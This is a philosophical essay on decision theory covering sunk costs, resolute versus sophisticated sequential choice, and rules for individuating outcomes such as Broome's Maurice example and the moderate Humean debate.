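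Doody considers the objection that someone who goes to the opera to hide a mistake isn't honouring sunk costs. If unused tickets exploded, people would use them to stay alive, and nobody would call that a fallacy. He replies that the link between the lost money and the wish to hide a mistake is much closer than the link between a ticket and a bomb. He also accepts, following Kelly, that "honouring sunk costs" could mean being moved only by the expense itself. His argument doesn't show that honouring sunk costs in that sense is rational, but he doubts that anyone ever does it.

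The economists' advice to ignore sunk costs then risks becoming a rule that nobody breaks, which is a form of the triviality that worried Tversky. The advice still applies to people who want only money, as Doody grants. A critic has to find out what anyone else wants before calling them irrational.

### Because I decided to

A simpler reason for Clara to go might be that she decided to. Cullity explains why many philosophers reject this as a reason. Suppose someone decides to take a drug because he wrongly believes it will cure him, when it will only cause him slight discomfort. Before he decided, he had reason not to take it. If his decision adds a reason that outweighs the discomfort, his false belief that he ought to take the drug becomes true. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The reasons for deciding to do something are just the reasons for doing it, so it is hard to see how a mistaken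 response to them could become a further reason.

The same problem arises if the decision becomes part of the outcome. Suppose one option is worth 10 and another 8, and carrying out a decision adds 3. Before the agent decides, the bonus is available for both, so the first option is better, 13 to 11. If she mistakenly decides on the second, it is then worth 11 and the first 10. Any mistake that loses less than the bonus becomes the right choice once she has made it. The extreme case is a utility function that only subtracts 1 for each departure from the plan. If an agent valued nothing else, any plan would be optimal for her once she had adopted it.

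Cullity allows that decisions can affect reasons. If Melbourne and Tasmania are equally good places for a holiday and he decides on Tasmania, he no longer has a sufficient reason to go to Melbourne. A group that decides by a fair procedure can also have a reason to carry out its decision, even a mistaken one, but that reason comes from fairness, as it did for the mother's toss. Cullity concludes that having decided is never a complete reason by itself.

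Even so, it seems irrational to decide on something and then do nothing about it. John Broome explains this without treating decisions as reasons. Broome originally proposed, as Cullity states it, that you ought to see to it that, if you intend an end and believe some means is necessary for it, you intend the means. You can comply by intending the means or by giving up the end. Cullity gives the example of a man who decides to go to a concert against his better judgement and is then too lazy to book a ticket. Broome's requirement explains what is wrong with the man's laziness without implying that he had any reason to go.

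This avoids bootstrapping, but it gives little support to dynamic consistency. Ana can intend on Monday to study, then drop that intention on Friday when she sees the party invitation. She satisfies the requirement throughout if she never intends an end without also intending the means.

An earlier decision seems to matter more when the agent can't rank her options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and the two aren't equally good. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain, and at its foot he may just as reasonably turn back. But by then he has damaged his son's trust, so he ends up worse off than if he had never left home. He avoids this result if he keeps to his first choice.

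Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie (2025), in *Choices without preferences*, apply incomplete preferences to familiar anomalies of choice. According to IESE Business School's *No, honoring sunk costs is not always irrational* (2025), they argue that people with such preferences can rationally stick with a choice for reasons such as consistency and stability. Bootstrapping is less of a worry here because neither option would have been a mistake.

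Yet adding a small value for keeping to one's plan wouldn't explain why Abraham should carry on, because slightly improving one of two incommensurable options need not make it better than the other. In the encyclopedia's example, an extra day at the beach doesn't settle whether a woman should take a holiday with her children or a two-month painting course. If Abraham's first decision settles the matter, it must do so through a rule about how to choose rather than by adding another good to the outcome.

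### Telling a value from an excuse

After making a choice, anyone can claim to value the past. The claim is easier to believe if it also predicts what the person does in other situations, including some in which acting on that value means giving up something else she wants.

One test of whether an agent values keeping to a past plan is whether she would pay to do so. Clara's aversion to waste makes going to the opera worth $20 more to her than staying at home. If the trains stop, she should pay for a taxi that costs $15 but not one that costs $25. Someone who goes only out of habit may stay at home once she has to pay a fare.

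Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is a harsher test. A billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness, and the money arrives before it is time to drink, whether or not the person then drinks. Most people would struggle to form the intention, because they know they will have no reason to drink when the afternoon comes. A person who cared more about carrying out her decisions than about a day's illness could form it easily. Drinking the toxin achieves nothing worthwhile, so the puzzle separates the value of having decided from the value of completing something.

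Another test is whether Clara avoids plans she may have to break. Suppose she knows when she buys the ticket that the opera will be worth $200 to her if she is in the mood and $10 if she isn't. Without her aversion to waste, she should buy the ticket if she is at least 63 percent sure of being in the mood. With it, she has to be about 68 percent sure, because she will make herself go even when she isn't in the mood. If the aversion is real, it should make her less willing to buy tickets. Nozick's theatregoer is an exception, since he buys tickets to force himself to go.

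The same test can expose excuses for abandoning a plan. Suppose Ana plans on Monday to study on Friday evening, but drifts into a party instead. She explains that a party she drifts into after planning to study is better than anything else she could do that evening. If that is a stable preference, she already had it on Monday. She should then have been pleased by a forecast that her plan would fail, and she might even have made the plan in order to abandon it. If the forecast would have worried her, her explanation doesn't describe what she valued when she made the plan.

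She can also ask whether she cares equally about plans that others made for her. If a friend bought Clara's ticket, leaving it unused wastes the same $100, so someone who hates waste should feel about as much pressure to go. Kelly's example passes this test because the sacrifices in it are other people's. But several studies Doody cites found that people are more inclined to honour sunk costs when they feel responsible for the original mistake, which suggests that many of them are protecting their record rather than preventing waste. A person could reasonably care more about her own plans because she values running her own life, but then she should give that as her reason, not the wasted money.

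## Whether resolute choice is sophisticated choice with richer outcomes

Clara could show that she minds waste by paying for a taxi to the opera. The resolute Ana may similarly value doing what she planned. If that is why she studies on Friday, she may just be a sophisticated planner with one more value, and resolute choice would not be a separate way of choosing in sequence.

### The collapse argument

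The argument that resolute choice collapses into sophisticated choice has five steps.

1. At the later choice point, the resolute agent keeps to her plan, although she could do something else.
2. She does so willingly. Nobody forces her, and it isn't a slip.
3. An agent who willingly chooses one option over another prefers it at that moment. So she now prefers keeping to the plan.
4. Without the earlier plan, she would choose the other option. What she prefers must therefore include the fact that she planned it, so "doing as planned" is part of the outcome she values.
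5. A sophisticated planner who valued doing as planned would predict this preference, adopt the same plan and carry it out.

Suppose doing as planned adds 4 to the value of an option. On Friday the party is worth 6 to Ana, and studying is worth 4 + 4 = 8 if she planned to study. A sophisticated Ana predicts this on Monday, so she plans to study and doesn't pay for the lock-in. She gets her favourite outcome and never chooses against her preferences. In this tree, she makes the same choices as the resolute Ana.

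McClennen has a good reason to resist this conclusion. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book on dynamic choice, he recalls his argument that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay someone a modest fee for a service she could have performed herself, even though she would have done better without the fee however events turned out. This counts against sophisticated choice only if the sophisticated and the resolute agent want the same things. If the resolute Ana has an extra value, saving the fee is no more to her credit than it would be if she hated parties.

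Verbeek reports a related complaint by the philosopher David Velleman, that people can defend almost any rule of choice by its success if they may decide what counts as success. For example, a rule of unconditional cooperation always succeeds if success means making an effort to cooperate. Someone who defended resolute choice by adding "doing as planned" to Ana's values would succeed just as trivially.

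### How a plan can shape a preference

McClennen begins his account with subtree separability, a condition he rejects. Lotito explains that McClennen distinguishes three ways an agent can evaluate her remaining options at a later choice point. She can ask which options she now finds acceptable, which continue a plan she found acceptable at the start, or which she would accept in a new tree with no history. Dynamic consistency requires her present evaluation to match her original plan, while separability requires it to match what she would choose in the new tree.

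On Friday, Ana's original plan conflicts with the choice she would make by considering only the new tree. If she is sophisticated, she chooses by the new tree and adjusts her Monday plan to fit, whereas if she is resolute, she follows the original plan. For McClennen, then, Ana's plan helps determine what she will prefer on Friday, so that preference isn't a fixed fact that she can only predict on Monday.

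In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, the philosopher Adrian Piper describes this as a rule that comes out of the agent's planning, guides her later choices and shapes her preferences to fit it. If so, McClennen can accept that Ana prefers studying when Friday comes, but he denies that she must value doing as planned. Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice* cites a note in which McClennen considers someone who simply likes to choose consistently with her earlier choices. He dismisses this case as ad hoc because whether anyone has such a taste is arbitrary.

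It seems possible for a plan to affect what an agent prefers without being something she values. Someone who wants lemonade on hot days and cocoa on cold ones doesn't necessarily value heat. A theorist can write "lemonade on a hot day" into the outcomes and predict her drinks correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that she would pay for hotter weather.

McClennen still has to explain what reason Ana has on Friday to defer to the plan. Piper illustrates McClennen's answer with Irene, who wants to diet but knows she will be tempted to stop. If she can't rely on herself, she will have her dentist wire her jaw shut.

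| | Sticks to the diet | Has her jaw wired | Abandons the diet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Irene when she plans | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Irene when tempted | 3 | 1 | 5 |

At both times Irene ranks sticking to the diet above the wired jaw. According to McClennen, this gives her a reason to comply even when she is tempted, because by being resolute she avoids something she would have liked less. The same holds for Ana if on Friday she would rather study for free than study after paying the fee.

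By the time Irene is tempted, however, she no longer faces the dentist. Sticking to the diet is worth 3 to her, and abandoning it is worth 5. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at getting off lightly can be powerful incentives. But if Irene sticks to the diet out of gratitude, the collapse argument seems right about her, because a theorist can add the gratitude to the outcome and a sophisticated Irene can predict that she will feel it.

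*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) examines McClennen's idea that resolve is cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves. If the selves are separate agents, the later one never agreed to anything. The paper compares her to a farmer who takes a break from harvesting and comes back to find that a neighbour has finished the job, hoping for help in return. Unless he cares about being nice or social norms, he has no reason to repay a favour he didn't ask for. If the selves are one agent who has changed her mind, her earlier preferences have lost their authority. It would be bizarre for a farmer to insist on helping a neighbour who now prefers to harvest alone.

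The paper adds that an agent who cared enough about satisfying all her selves would already rank keeping to the plan first when temptation came. This resembles the collapse argument but ends in a dilemma. Either the agent has the further concern and needs no special theory of resolve, or she lacks it and has no reason to be resolute.

This objection is strong against Irene and Ana, whose tastes change, but weaker against McClennen's gambler. He wants money throughout, so he isn't serving a taste he has lost when he takes the gamble he planned. He can take into account the risk he has already borne, as Machina's agent does. To show that he shouldn't, his critics would have to defend separability.

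### Whether people can carry out resolutions

A more direct way to stop the collapse argument is to deny that resolute agents exist, an objection McClennen himself states in *The feasibility of resolute choice*. On this view, people make resolutions but always choose as they would in a new tree, so those who try to be resolute behave like naive planners. McClennen can show that sophisticated choice does worse only by comparing it with a feasible plan, so his case for resolute choice fails if nobody can carry out resolute plans.

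Part of the reply is that the objection assumes what it needs to prove. Verbeek borrows Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of a performable plan, which gives the agent no reason to deviate once she has begun it. Ana's plan to study is unperformable only if on Friday she must look at her options as if for the first time. If she rejects separability, she doesn't look at them that way, so the plan is performable.

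That answers the objection in principle, but whether people can do this is an empirical question. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) considers theories on which a resolution is an intention backed by a further intention or desire to keep it. It casts doubt on whether the addition would help, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in so vivid. The same doubt applies to the sophisticated Ana who values doing as planned, since her 4 extra units may seem much smaller to her when her friends are at the door.

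Scott Shapiro instead holds that resolutions are effective because a genuine decision removes the other options. Ana would then study on Friday because there was nothing else she could do, and the collapse argument would fail at its first step. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, objects that deciding would then always prevent weakness of will. In his example, an office worker decides to go home instead of joining his friends in a bar. If he later gives in, we want to say that he failed to do what he had decided, but Shapiro would have to say that he never really decided.

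### Changing the deliberation, not the preference

Someone can also keep to a plan willingly while still preferring to break it. In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) holds that we should judge ways of deliberating by how well they serve an agent's preferences. On his view, an act is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it, even if the agent prefers another act when the time comes.

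His original case, as *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* presents it, comes from David Hume. Two farmers, A and B, could help each other with the harvest, and A's field ripens first. Each would most like to receive help without returning it. Mutual help comes second for both, harvesting alone third, and giving help without receiving any last. Once B has helped him, A will prefer not to return the favour. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone.

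A and B could do better if A were able to give a sincere assurance that he would help in return. Gauthier proposes that when the time comes to act on the assurance, A should compare how well he will do if he keeps it with how well he would have done if he had never given it. Without it, he would have harvested alone. If he keeps it, he gets mutual help, which he ranks higher, so he should help B. He still prefers not to help, but he doesn't decide on the basis of that preference.

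The collapse argument seems weakest here. A ranks the outcomes the same way before and after B's work, and that ranking already explains why he benefits from being able to give a believable assurance. A theorist can predict A's behaviour by attributing to him a dislike of breaking assurances. But A could truthfully say that he would rather be at home and is helping only because this way of deliberating got his own harvest in.

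Gauthier's procedure works less well for temptation. The paper's example is someone who plans to watch one episode of a television series during her coffee break:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the break | one episode | none | two episodes |
| After one episode | two episodes | one episode | none |

Like Ana, she will later want something different. If she is sophisticated, she watches nothing, although at every point she prefers one episode to none. Suppose she instead resolves to watch only one. After the episode, she asks Gauthier's two questions and finds that keeping the resolution is better than never having made it, so she stops.

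But this procedure is supposed to be best by her own preferences, and those have changed. After the first episode, she most prefers a procedure that lets her watch another. Gauthier later suggested that people in this position keep a preference about more distant choices, so even now she would like to watch only one episode tomorrow. The paper argues that this doesn't commit her to stopping today, because she would most like a procedure that makes an exception just this once.

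The paper concludes that arguments of this kind either fail or are unnecessary. If her shifting preferences determine what is best, stopping isn't best. If those preferences misrepresent underlying desires that never shifted, she should stop for the ordinary reason that this is what she really wants.

It allows one exception, when her underlying desires leave open whether to rank one episode or two first. A procedure that makes her stick to either ranking would then save her from watching nothing, which is definitely worse. Here resolve would help her in a way that a more accurate list of her desires could not. The case resembles Abraham's, where an earlier choice settled what his values left open.

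### Wise choice

Rabinowicz (1995) argues in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* that foresight and resolve need not conflict. They appear to conflict because each comes with an assumption he rejects. Sophisticated choice assumes separability of preferences, so the agent predicts that at each later node she will want whatever she would want if the decision tree began there. Resolute choice assumes reduction to normal form, so the agent ranks her plans as if she could settle everything with one irrevocable choice.

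Rabinowicz's "wise choice" drops both separability and reduction. A planner who drops separability can predict that her preferences will adjust to the plan she adopts. If she predicts that they won't adjust enough for her to follow a plan, dropping reduction lets her reject it, even if it would be best if she carried it out.

Suppose Ana's preferences will adjust to a plan to study with probability q, and that otherwise she will go to the party. If we treat her Monday values as utilities, leaving Friday open is worth 10q + 0 · (1 − q), and the lock-in is worth 8. A wise Ana leaves Friday open if q is above 0.8 and pays for the lock-in if it is lower. She acts like the sophisticated Ana of the original example if she is certain that plans have no effect on her (q = 0), and like the resolute one if she is certain that her preferences will adjust (q = 1).

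This is an attractive way to answer the charge that resolutions are impossible, because it makes the strength of a resolution a fact about a particular person, which she can estimate. It also makes part of the dispute verbal. Bradley and Stefánsson define sophistication by foresight and treat separability as an additional condition, so a wise planner counts as sophisticated. Lotito uses McClennen's definition, on which a sophisticated agent accepts separability, so a wise planner doesn't count as one.

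Some formal models make resolve and preference agree by definition. An economics paper on the 'Sure-Thing Principle' describes what it calls resolute conditioning, an idea it relates to the work of Machina and McClennen. Resolute conditioning constructs the agent's later preferences so that she wants to follow the plan she judged best at the start. Such a model is useful for working out what consistent planners do, but it doesn't distinguish those who resist temptation from those who never feel any.

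In a later paper, *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz also separates the benefits of resolve from the demands of rationality. He accepts that a resolute agent can't be exploited through a series of trades, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, suggesting that its demands apply to actions locally, not globally. On that view, if Ana's preferences don't adjust, she makes no mistake by going to the party, even though she would have done better by the values she held on Monday if they had adjusted.

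### Where the behaviour differs

In the original tree, the sophisticated Ana who values doing as planned acts like the resolute Ana. We have to compare them in other situations to find out whether that value captures resolve.

Two versions of resolve are worth testing. In the familiar one, the agent keeps to the best plan they actually made. The other comes from White (2017), whose main subject is the "self-torturer", a character in a philosophical puzzle whose individually attractive choices lead to a result he would never have chosen. White also describes passing a doughnut shop and thinking that one doughnut would make practically no difference to his weight or health. He argues that we should assess such choices by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not the person adopted it.

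According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen similarly endorses the possibility that what someone would have resolved can bear on her choice even if she never considered the matter.

The table compares three versions of Ana. The first is sophisticated and adds 4 to any option she planned. The other two have her usual values, and on Friday they rank free study above the lock-in.

| Situation | Values doing as planned | Keeps the best plan she made | Follows the plan she should have made |
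| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She planned to study | studies | studies | studies |
| She made no plan | party | party | studies |
| She planned to revise the wrong subject | revises the wrong subject | drops the plan and goes to the party | revises the right subject |
| She is offered the lock-in, with the party worth 6 | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| She is offered the lock-in, with the party worth 9 | pays | refuses | refuses |

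When Ana makes no plan, she has nothing to keep to, so both the plan-valuing Ana and the ordinary resolute Ana go to the party. Only the Ana based on White's view studies, and valuing doing as planned can't explain why she does, since she made no plan.

For the mistaken plan, suppose revising economics is worth 4 on Friday and revising history is worth 3. On Monday Ana settled on history through an error in reasoning, although economics was better for her on both days. The plan-valuing Ana notices the error, but keeping to the plan adds 4 to the value of revising history. The bootstrapping problem therefore returns, and she revises history because it is now worth 7, more than the party at 6 or economics at 4. The resolute Ana needn't stick to history, since Lotito requires dynamic consistency only in cases without new information or involuntary error. But if her mistake cancels the plan,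 she no longer has a resolution to stop her going to the party.

The agents respond differently to the lock-in only if the temptation is strong enough. When the party is worth 6, the plan-valuing Ana knows she will study, so she has no reason to pay. When it is worth 9, studying as planned is worth only 8, so she pays because she knows she would otherwise give in. McClennen's reason for resolve depends on whether Ana would rather study for free than after paying, and she would, however good the party is. An agent fully guided by that reason therefore always turns down the lock-in, though a real person might not be so steady.

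The plan-valuing Ana should also welcome pointless plans. If she likes tea and coffee equally, she can gain 4 by deciding today which to drink tomorrow, while the resolute Ana gains nothing. A defender of the collapse argument could replace the bonus with a penalty for breaking plans, but then Ana should be wary of making plans, just as Clara should be wary of buying tickets.

The defender can keep revising the value to fit Ana's choices. For example, it could attach to following a reasonable plan, whatever she gives up by following it, with nothing gained by making the plan. The general construction guarantees that some version will match any pattern of choices she makes. But each revision makes it less plausible that anyone has discovered something Ana values. She might recognise "doing as planned" as one of her concerns, but a utility function that adds whatever is needed to each branch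 only records what she does.

### The same act for different reasons

Two agents who make the same choices in every tree might make them for different reasons. Cohen and Handfield (2010), in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, imagine a man who has trained for years to recite pi to 167 decimal places. On the day of a competition, a nervous benefactor uses a device in the man's brain to control his vocal cords. The right digits come out, but the man hasn't exercised his ability, because his efforts didn't produce them.

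They argue that resolve is likewise an ability separate from the abilities to judge what is best and to decide on it. Their example is a diner who struggles with a menu and finally orders the salmon. While he waits, he sees other dishes go past and begins to doubt his choice. Resolve lets him keep to his order while his judgment wavers. He has good reasons to want this ability, since changing the order would cause a fuss and thinking about the other dishes would spoil his meal. He can have these reasons without valuing salmon more because he planned to eat it.

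Verbeek explains how such an ability could work, using Michael Bratman's theory that plans filter the options an agent considers. Once someone has decided to attend a conference, he no longer considers going to a faculty meeting at the same time unless he learns something new. If Ana plans this way, she doesn't compare 8 with 6 on Friday.

Verbeek thinks people need such filters because they have reason to distrust their later judgment. He contrasts Ulysses with Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls disgusting but has noticed that older boys come to like them. Ulysses has reason to think he may misjudge his options outside the bar, but Mark has no comparable reason to think he will be wrong at sixteen, so he shouldn't plan to avoid girls for life. If he makes that plan anyway, a general value placed on doing as planned still counts in favour of following it at sixteen, whereas Verbeek's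 explanation of resolve does not support following it.

These differences in reasoning matter only to someone who thinks preferences are more than patterns of choice. According to Verbeek, Jon Elster holds that an agent prefers x to y if and only if she chooses x when offered both. By that definition, she cannot choose against her preferences, and no argument is needed to infer a preference from a willing choice. Bradley and Stefánsson also speak of preferences as revealed in choice. They contrast their approach with that of the economist Marciano Siniscalchi, who treats dynamic consistency as a property of preferences and sophistication as a property of choices. He can therefore describe a sophisticated agent who plans her choices well although her preferences still conflict over time.

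Someone who holds Elster's view must say that the resolute Ana prefers studying on Friday. He can describe this as a history-dependent preference over coarse outcomes, or as a stable preference over outcomes that include her plan. If choices alone determine what someone prefers, neither description is truer than the other, and resolute choice is just sophisticated choice under a different description. The drawback is that he can't distinguish the Ulysses who resists the bar from one who never wanted a drink, unless they choose differently in some other situation.

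We therefore lose little predictive accuracy by treating resolute choice as a special case of sophisticated choice. Doing so also explains how resolute people can act as they do without somehow overriding everything they want. But it doesn't settle whether the sophisticated Ana wasted her fee. On McClennen's view, she could have saved the money by reasoning differently about the things she already values. On the redescription, only a person with different values would have saved it, which gives Ana no reason to think she made a mistake.

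## Rules for when two outcomes count as different

Whether the sophisticated Ana wasted her fee depends partly on whether "studying" and "studying as planned" are one outcome or two. Philosophers have proposed rules of individuation to settle such questions, and they developed most of them using a simpler case in which someone compares holidays two at a time.

### Maurice's holidays

The case comes from John Broome's book *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. As Filipović tells the story, Maurice thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, but not to visit Rome instead, because he thinks of that as cultured.

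His preferences violate transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They form a cycle like Herb's choices between shares, but Maurice has a sensible reason for each of them. The usual defence splits "home" in two, according to what he turned down. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

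Counting home as two outcomes removes the cycle, but it would have made any choices by Maurice consistent with transitivity. He chooses from three pairs of holidays, so there are eight possible patterns of choice. Transitivity rules out the two cyclic patterns if home is a single outcome, but rules out none if home is two. His three choices then connect the four outcomes in a line, so some ranking of the four fits whatever he chooses from each pair.

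Broome concludes that transitivity is empty unless rationality also forbids some preferences. If rationality required Maurice to be indifferent between the two versions of staying home, he would be irrational, because his ranking puts one first and the other last. With that requirement, transitivity again rules out both circular patterns.

### Broome's rule

Under Broome's rule, two outcomes count as different exactly when some difference between them could justify a rational person in preferring one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. A second version lets the theorist count the outcomes as different even without a justifier, but then requires the agent to be indifferent between them. According to Filipović, Broome treats the two versions as essentially the same condition.

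A justifier has to affect how good an outcome is. Maurice has one if it really is cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, instead reads the rule as treating the two homes as the same outcome. Herb has no justifier, since a Fiat share is just as good an investment whichever share he turned down to get it.

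Filipović describes a harder case, in which Maurice has a different reason for going mountaineering. If he stayed at home, he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. If feeling silly is a justifier, Broome needs to explain why Herb's dislike of certain pairs of shares isn't, and that seems to require a list of permitted feelings. If it isn't a justifier, Maurice has to ignore something he minds in order to be rational, and it is unclear why he should want to be rational in that sense.

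Baccelli and Mongin find the word "rational" in the rule ambiguous. A preference is rational in a thin sense if it fits the agent's other preferences, and in a thick sense only if it is also justified on its merits. For Sen's polite guest, the thin sense requires only that her choices fit a wish to be polite, while the thick sense also raises the question of whether politeness was appropriate on that occasion, and perhaps why anyone should value it. They point out that most decision theory uses only the thin sense. But the thin sense is too weak for Broome's rule, because a preference between two kinds of Fiat share can fit Herb's other preferences.

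### The argument against the moderate Humean

Broome uses Maurice to attack the Humean view that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean holds only this view. A moderate Humean also requires a person's preferences to be consistent, so she accepts transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory. She accepts a connection between means and ends as well, so someone who cares about two actions only for their results must not prefer the action with the worse result.

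Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. To stop transitivity from being empty, the moderate Humean must say that certain preferences, such as one between Herb's two kinds of Fiat share, are irrational in themselves, but no Humean can say this. In a passage that Mamou quotes, Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

The argument concerns what Broome calls practical preferences, which are preferences between things a person could choose between. The moderate Humean can try to answer it by appealing to preferences that are not practical.

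### Outcomes that nobody could choose between

Maurice's four outcomes make six pairs, but he can face only three of them as choices. He can't choose between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because by staying home he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome. For the same reason, he can't choose between the two outcomes in which he stays home.

Transitivity still applies to these non-practical preferences. Maurice prefers the first home (staying at home without being a coward) to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he must prefer the first home to mountaineering. If he says he would still rather climb, he is inconsistent.

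James Dreier defended the moderate Humean along these lines in 1996. As Filipović explains, Dreier thinks people can know such preferences fairly reliably by imagining the situation without the feature that bothers them. This is plausible for Maurice, who can easily say what he would do if nobody could call him a coward. But a Humean who defines preference by choice can't use this defence, because no choice could reveal the preferences it relies on.

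The theorems behind expected utility rely on even stranger preferences. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, explains that Leonard Savage's theorem needs the "rectangular field assumption". Under this assumption, a theorist may assign any outcome to any state, and the agent must be able to rank every resulting act, including those that give the same outcome in every state. The assumption is fairly harmless when outcomes are sums of money.

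The assumption is less harmless for the mother with one treat. Suppose there are four possible outcomes: Abigail wins a fair toss, Benjamin wins a fair toss, Abigail gets the treat outright, or Benjamin gets it outright. With two states, heads and tails, the assumption requires the mother to rank 4² = 16 acts. She could perform only four of them, namely the toss, the toss with the sides swapped and the two outright gifts. In one of the other twelve, Abigail wins a fair toss whether the coin lands heads or tails.

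Faria reports that Broome admits the difficulty but doesn't consider it serious. The expected utility formula doesn't imply the assumption, so it may be correct even if the assumption is false. Broome also expects that someone could derive much the same result without the assumption, though Faria objects that he gives no proof.

Faria adds that the assumption brings back the Allais problem, because the agent must still rank the original lotteries with no regret in them. That claim seems too strong. With the utilities used earlier, lottery B is worth 1.01 if losing causes no regret, and A, the certain million, is worth 1. If the agent prefers D to C, the sure-thing principle requires her to prefer this regret-free B to A. She can do that and still prefer A to the real B, which comes with regret. If she would refuse B even in the impossible case where losing couldn't upset her, regret doesn't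 explain her choices.

### Actual preferences and desired properties

Baccelli and Mongin take two further rules from Lara Buchak, who drew one from Dreier and the other from Philip Pettit. On Dreier's rule, two outcomes count as different if and only if the agent actually prefers one to the other. On Pettit's rule, they count as different if and only if they differ in properties that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

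Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers the mountains because he cares how that choice relates to staying at home. If Maurice hadn't noticed that his preferences were circular, or didn't care, Dreier would call them irrational. Pettit looks for the source of the preference, since he thinks people want things for their properties. Mamou illustrates this with John, who would like to go to the cinema but knows it would disappoint his mother, so the same outing has one property he likes and another he dislikes. In Maurice's case, the relevant property is cowardice.

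| Agent | Broome's rule | Dreier's rule | Pettit's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maurice, who minds being a coward | two homes, if refusing really is cowardly | two homes | two homes |
| Maurice, who doesn't care what he turned down | two homes, but his preferences still form a cycle | one home | one home |
| Herb, who cares only about returns | one Fiat share | one Fiat share | one Fiat share |
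| Herb, who also hates certain pairings | probably one Fiat share | two Fiat shares | two Fiat shares |

In the second row, Broome's rule lets a theorist count the two homes as different outcomes, but that doesn't mean Maurice prefers one to the other. If he is indifferent between them, his choices still violate transitivity. Dreier complains that a preference isn't rational merely because someone could rationalise it. His complaint therefore applies to a theorist who credits Maurice with a shame he doesn't feel, but less clearly to Broome's rule itself.

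The last row contains the main objection to the other two rules. In Filipović's example, Herb hates the idea of buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is a Renault. The example can also include whatever non-practical preferences Dreier requires. Filipović objects that these additions don't make Herb's choices any less circular, and that one could add similar details to any cycle.

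The moderate Humean can partly answer this. Herb may hate Fiat in that pairing because he expects it to earn less there. He is then mistaken, since the share earns the same in either case, and Hume allowed that a preference based on a false judgement can be unreasonable. If his hatred has nothing to do with returns, he wants something besides money. He is odd, but it is harder to accuse him of inconsistency.

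Mamou raises a different objection to Dreier's test. Mauricette makes the same cycle of choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city, and home over Rome because she feels homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem reasonable, but unlike Maurice, she needn't prefer "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering.

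This shows that the same question doesn't suit everyone. Mauricette's ranking distinguishes between versions of Rome rather than versions of staying at home, so she should prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home. Mamou anticipates this reply and objects that an agent would then have to check all her imaginary preferences before she could claim to be rational. That would be a heavy burden, though a critic can ask about just the one distinction she relies on.

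Mamou's other character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she prefers "home, having turned down Rome" to mountaineering, because she would be so relieved not to be homesick. Mamou thinks that Alanis passes Maurice's test and that this doesn't justify her preferences. But if relief makes staying home better for her when Rome was the alternative, she does distinguish between the two ways of staying home, and the test seems to give the right result.

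Baccelli and Mongin raise a more practical difficulty, which is that the theorist has to know whether the agent can tell the outcomes apart and whether she ranks them as he supposes. Asking the polite guest would probably be enough. Someone who makes Allais's choices might say that she would regret losing with B, but this wouldn't establish that she distinguishes two outcomes in which she wins nothing, because regret could influence her preferences without being part of any outcome. Baccelli and Mongin still think Dreier's rule is the best of the three. They would supplement it with Broome's in easy cases like the invitation to tea, where a theorist may assume the preference that makes sense of the agent's choices without investigating further.

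They also doubt that Pettit's rule is separate, because the properties someone desires are her reasons for her preferences. The two rules can give different answers when properties cancel out. Suppose Maurice's sister cooked him dinner whenever he turned down the mountains, and the dinner exactly made up for his shame. The two outcomes in which he stays home would differ in properties he cares about, but he would be indifferent between them. Whether they count as different wouldn't affect what he should choose. Pettit also drew the broader conclusion that decision theory depends on everyday psychology to identify outcomes, but Mamou finds this unconvincing.

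Ana can still violate dynamic consistency under all three rules. Her excuse was that a party she drifts into after planning to study is better than any other evening. This would probably fail under Broome's rule, since breaking a plan doesn't seem to make a party better. It fails under Dreier's rule if she had no such preference on Monday, and under Pettit's unless she can name something she likes about drifting. Studying as planned is more likely to count as a different outcome under all three rules, because people do value keeping their resolutions.

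### Leaving the description to another theory

Mamou thinks Broome's argument requires decision theory to do something outside its scope. Anyone who describes a decision problem implicitly claims that the description includes everything the agent cares about. If Maurice cares only about where he goes, the description with one "home" outcome is complete and his preferences are irrational. If he also cares about cowardice, only the description with two "home" outcomes is complete, and his preferences are fine. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete, so he can't switch between them to suit himself.

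On this view, decision theory doesn't determine which description is right, and Mamou would leave that to a separate theory of representation. Moderate Humeanism concerns preferences under a given description, so it neither allows nor forbids limits on how people describe their problems. Broome's argument therefore fails on this view.

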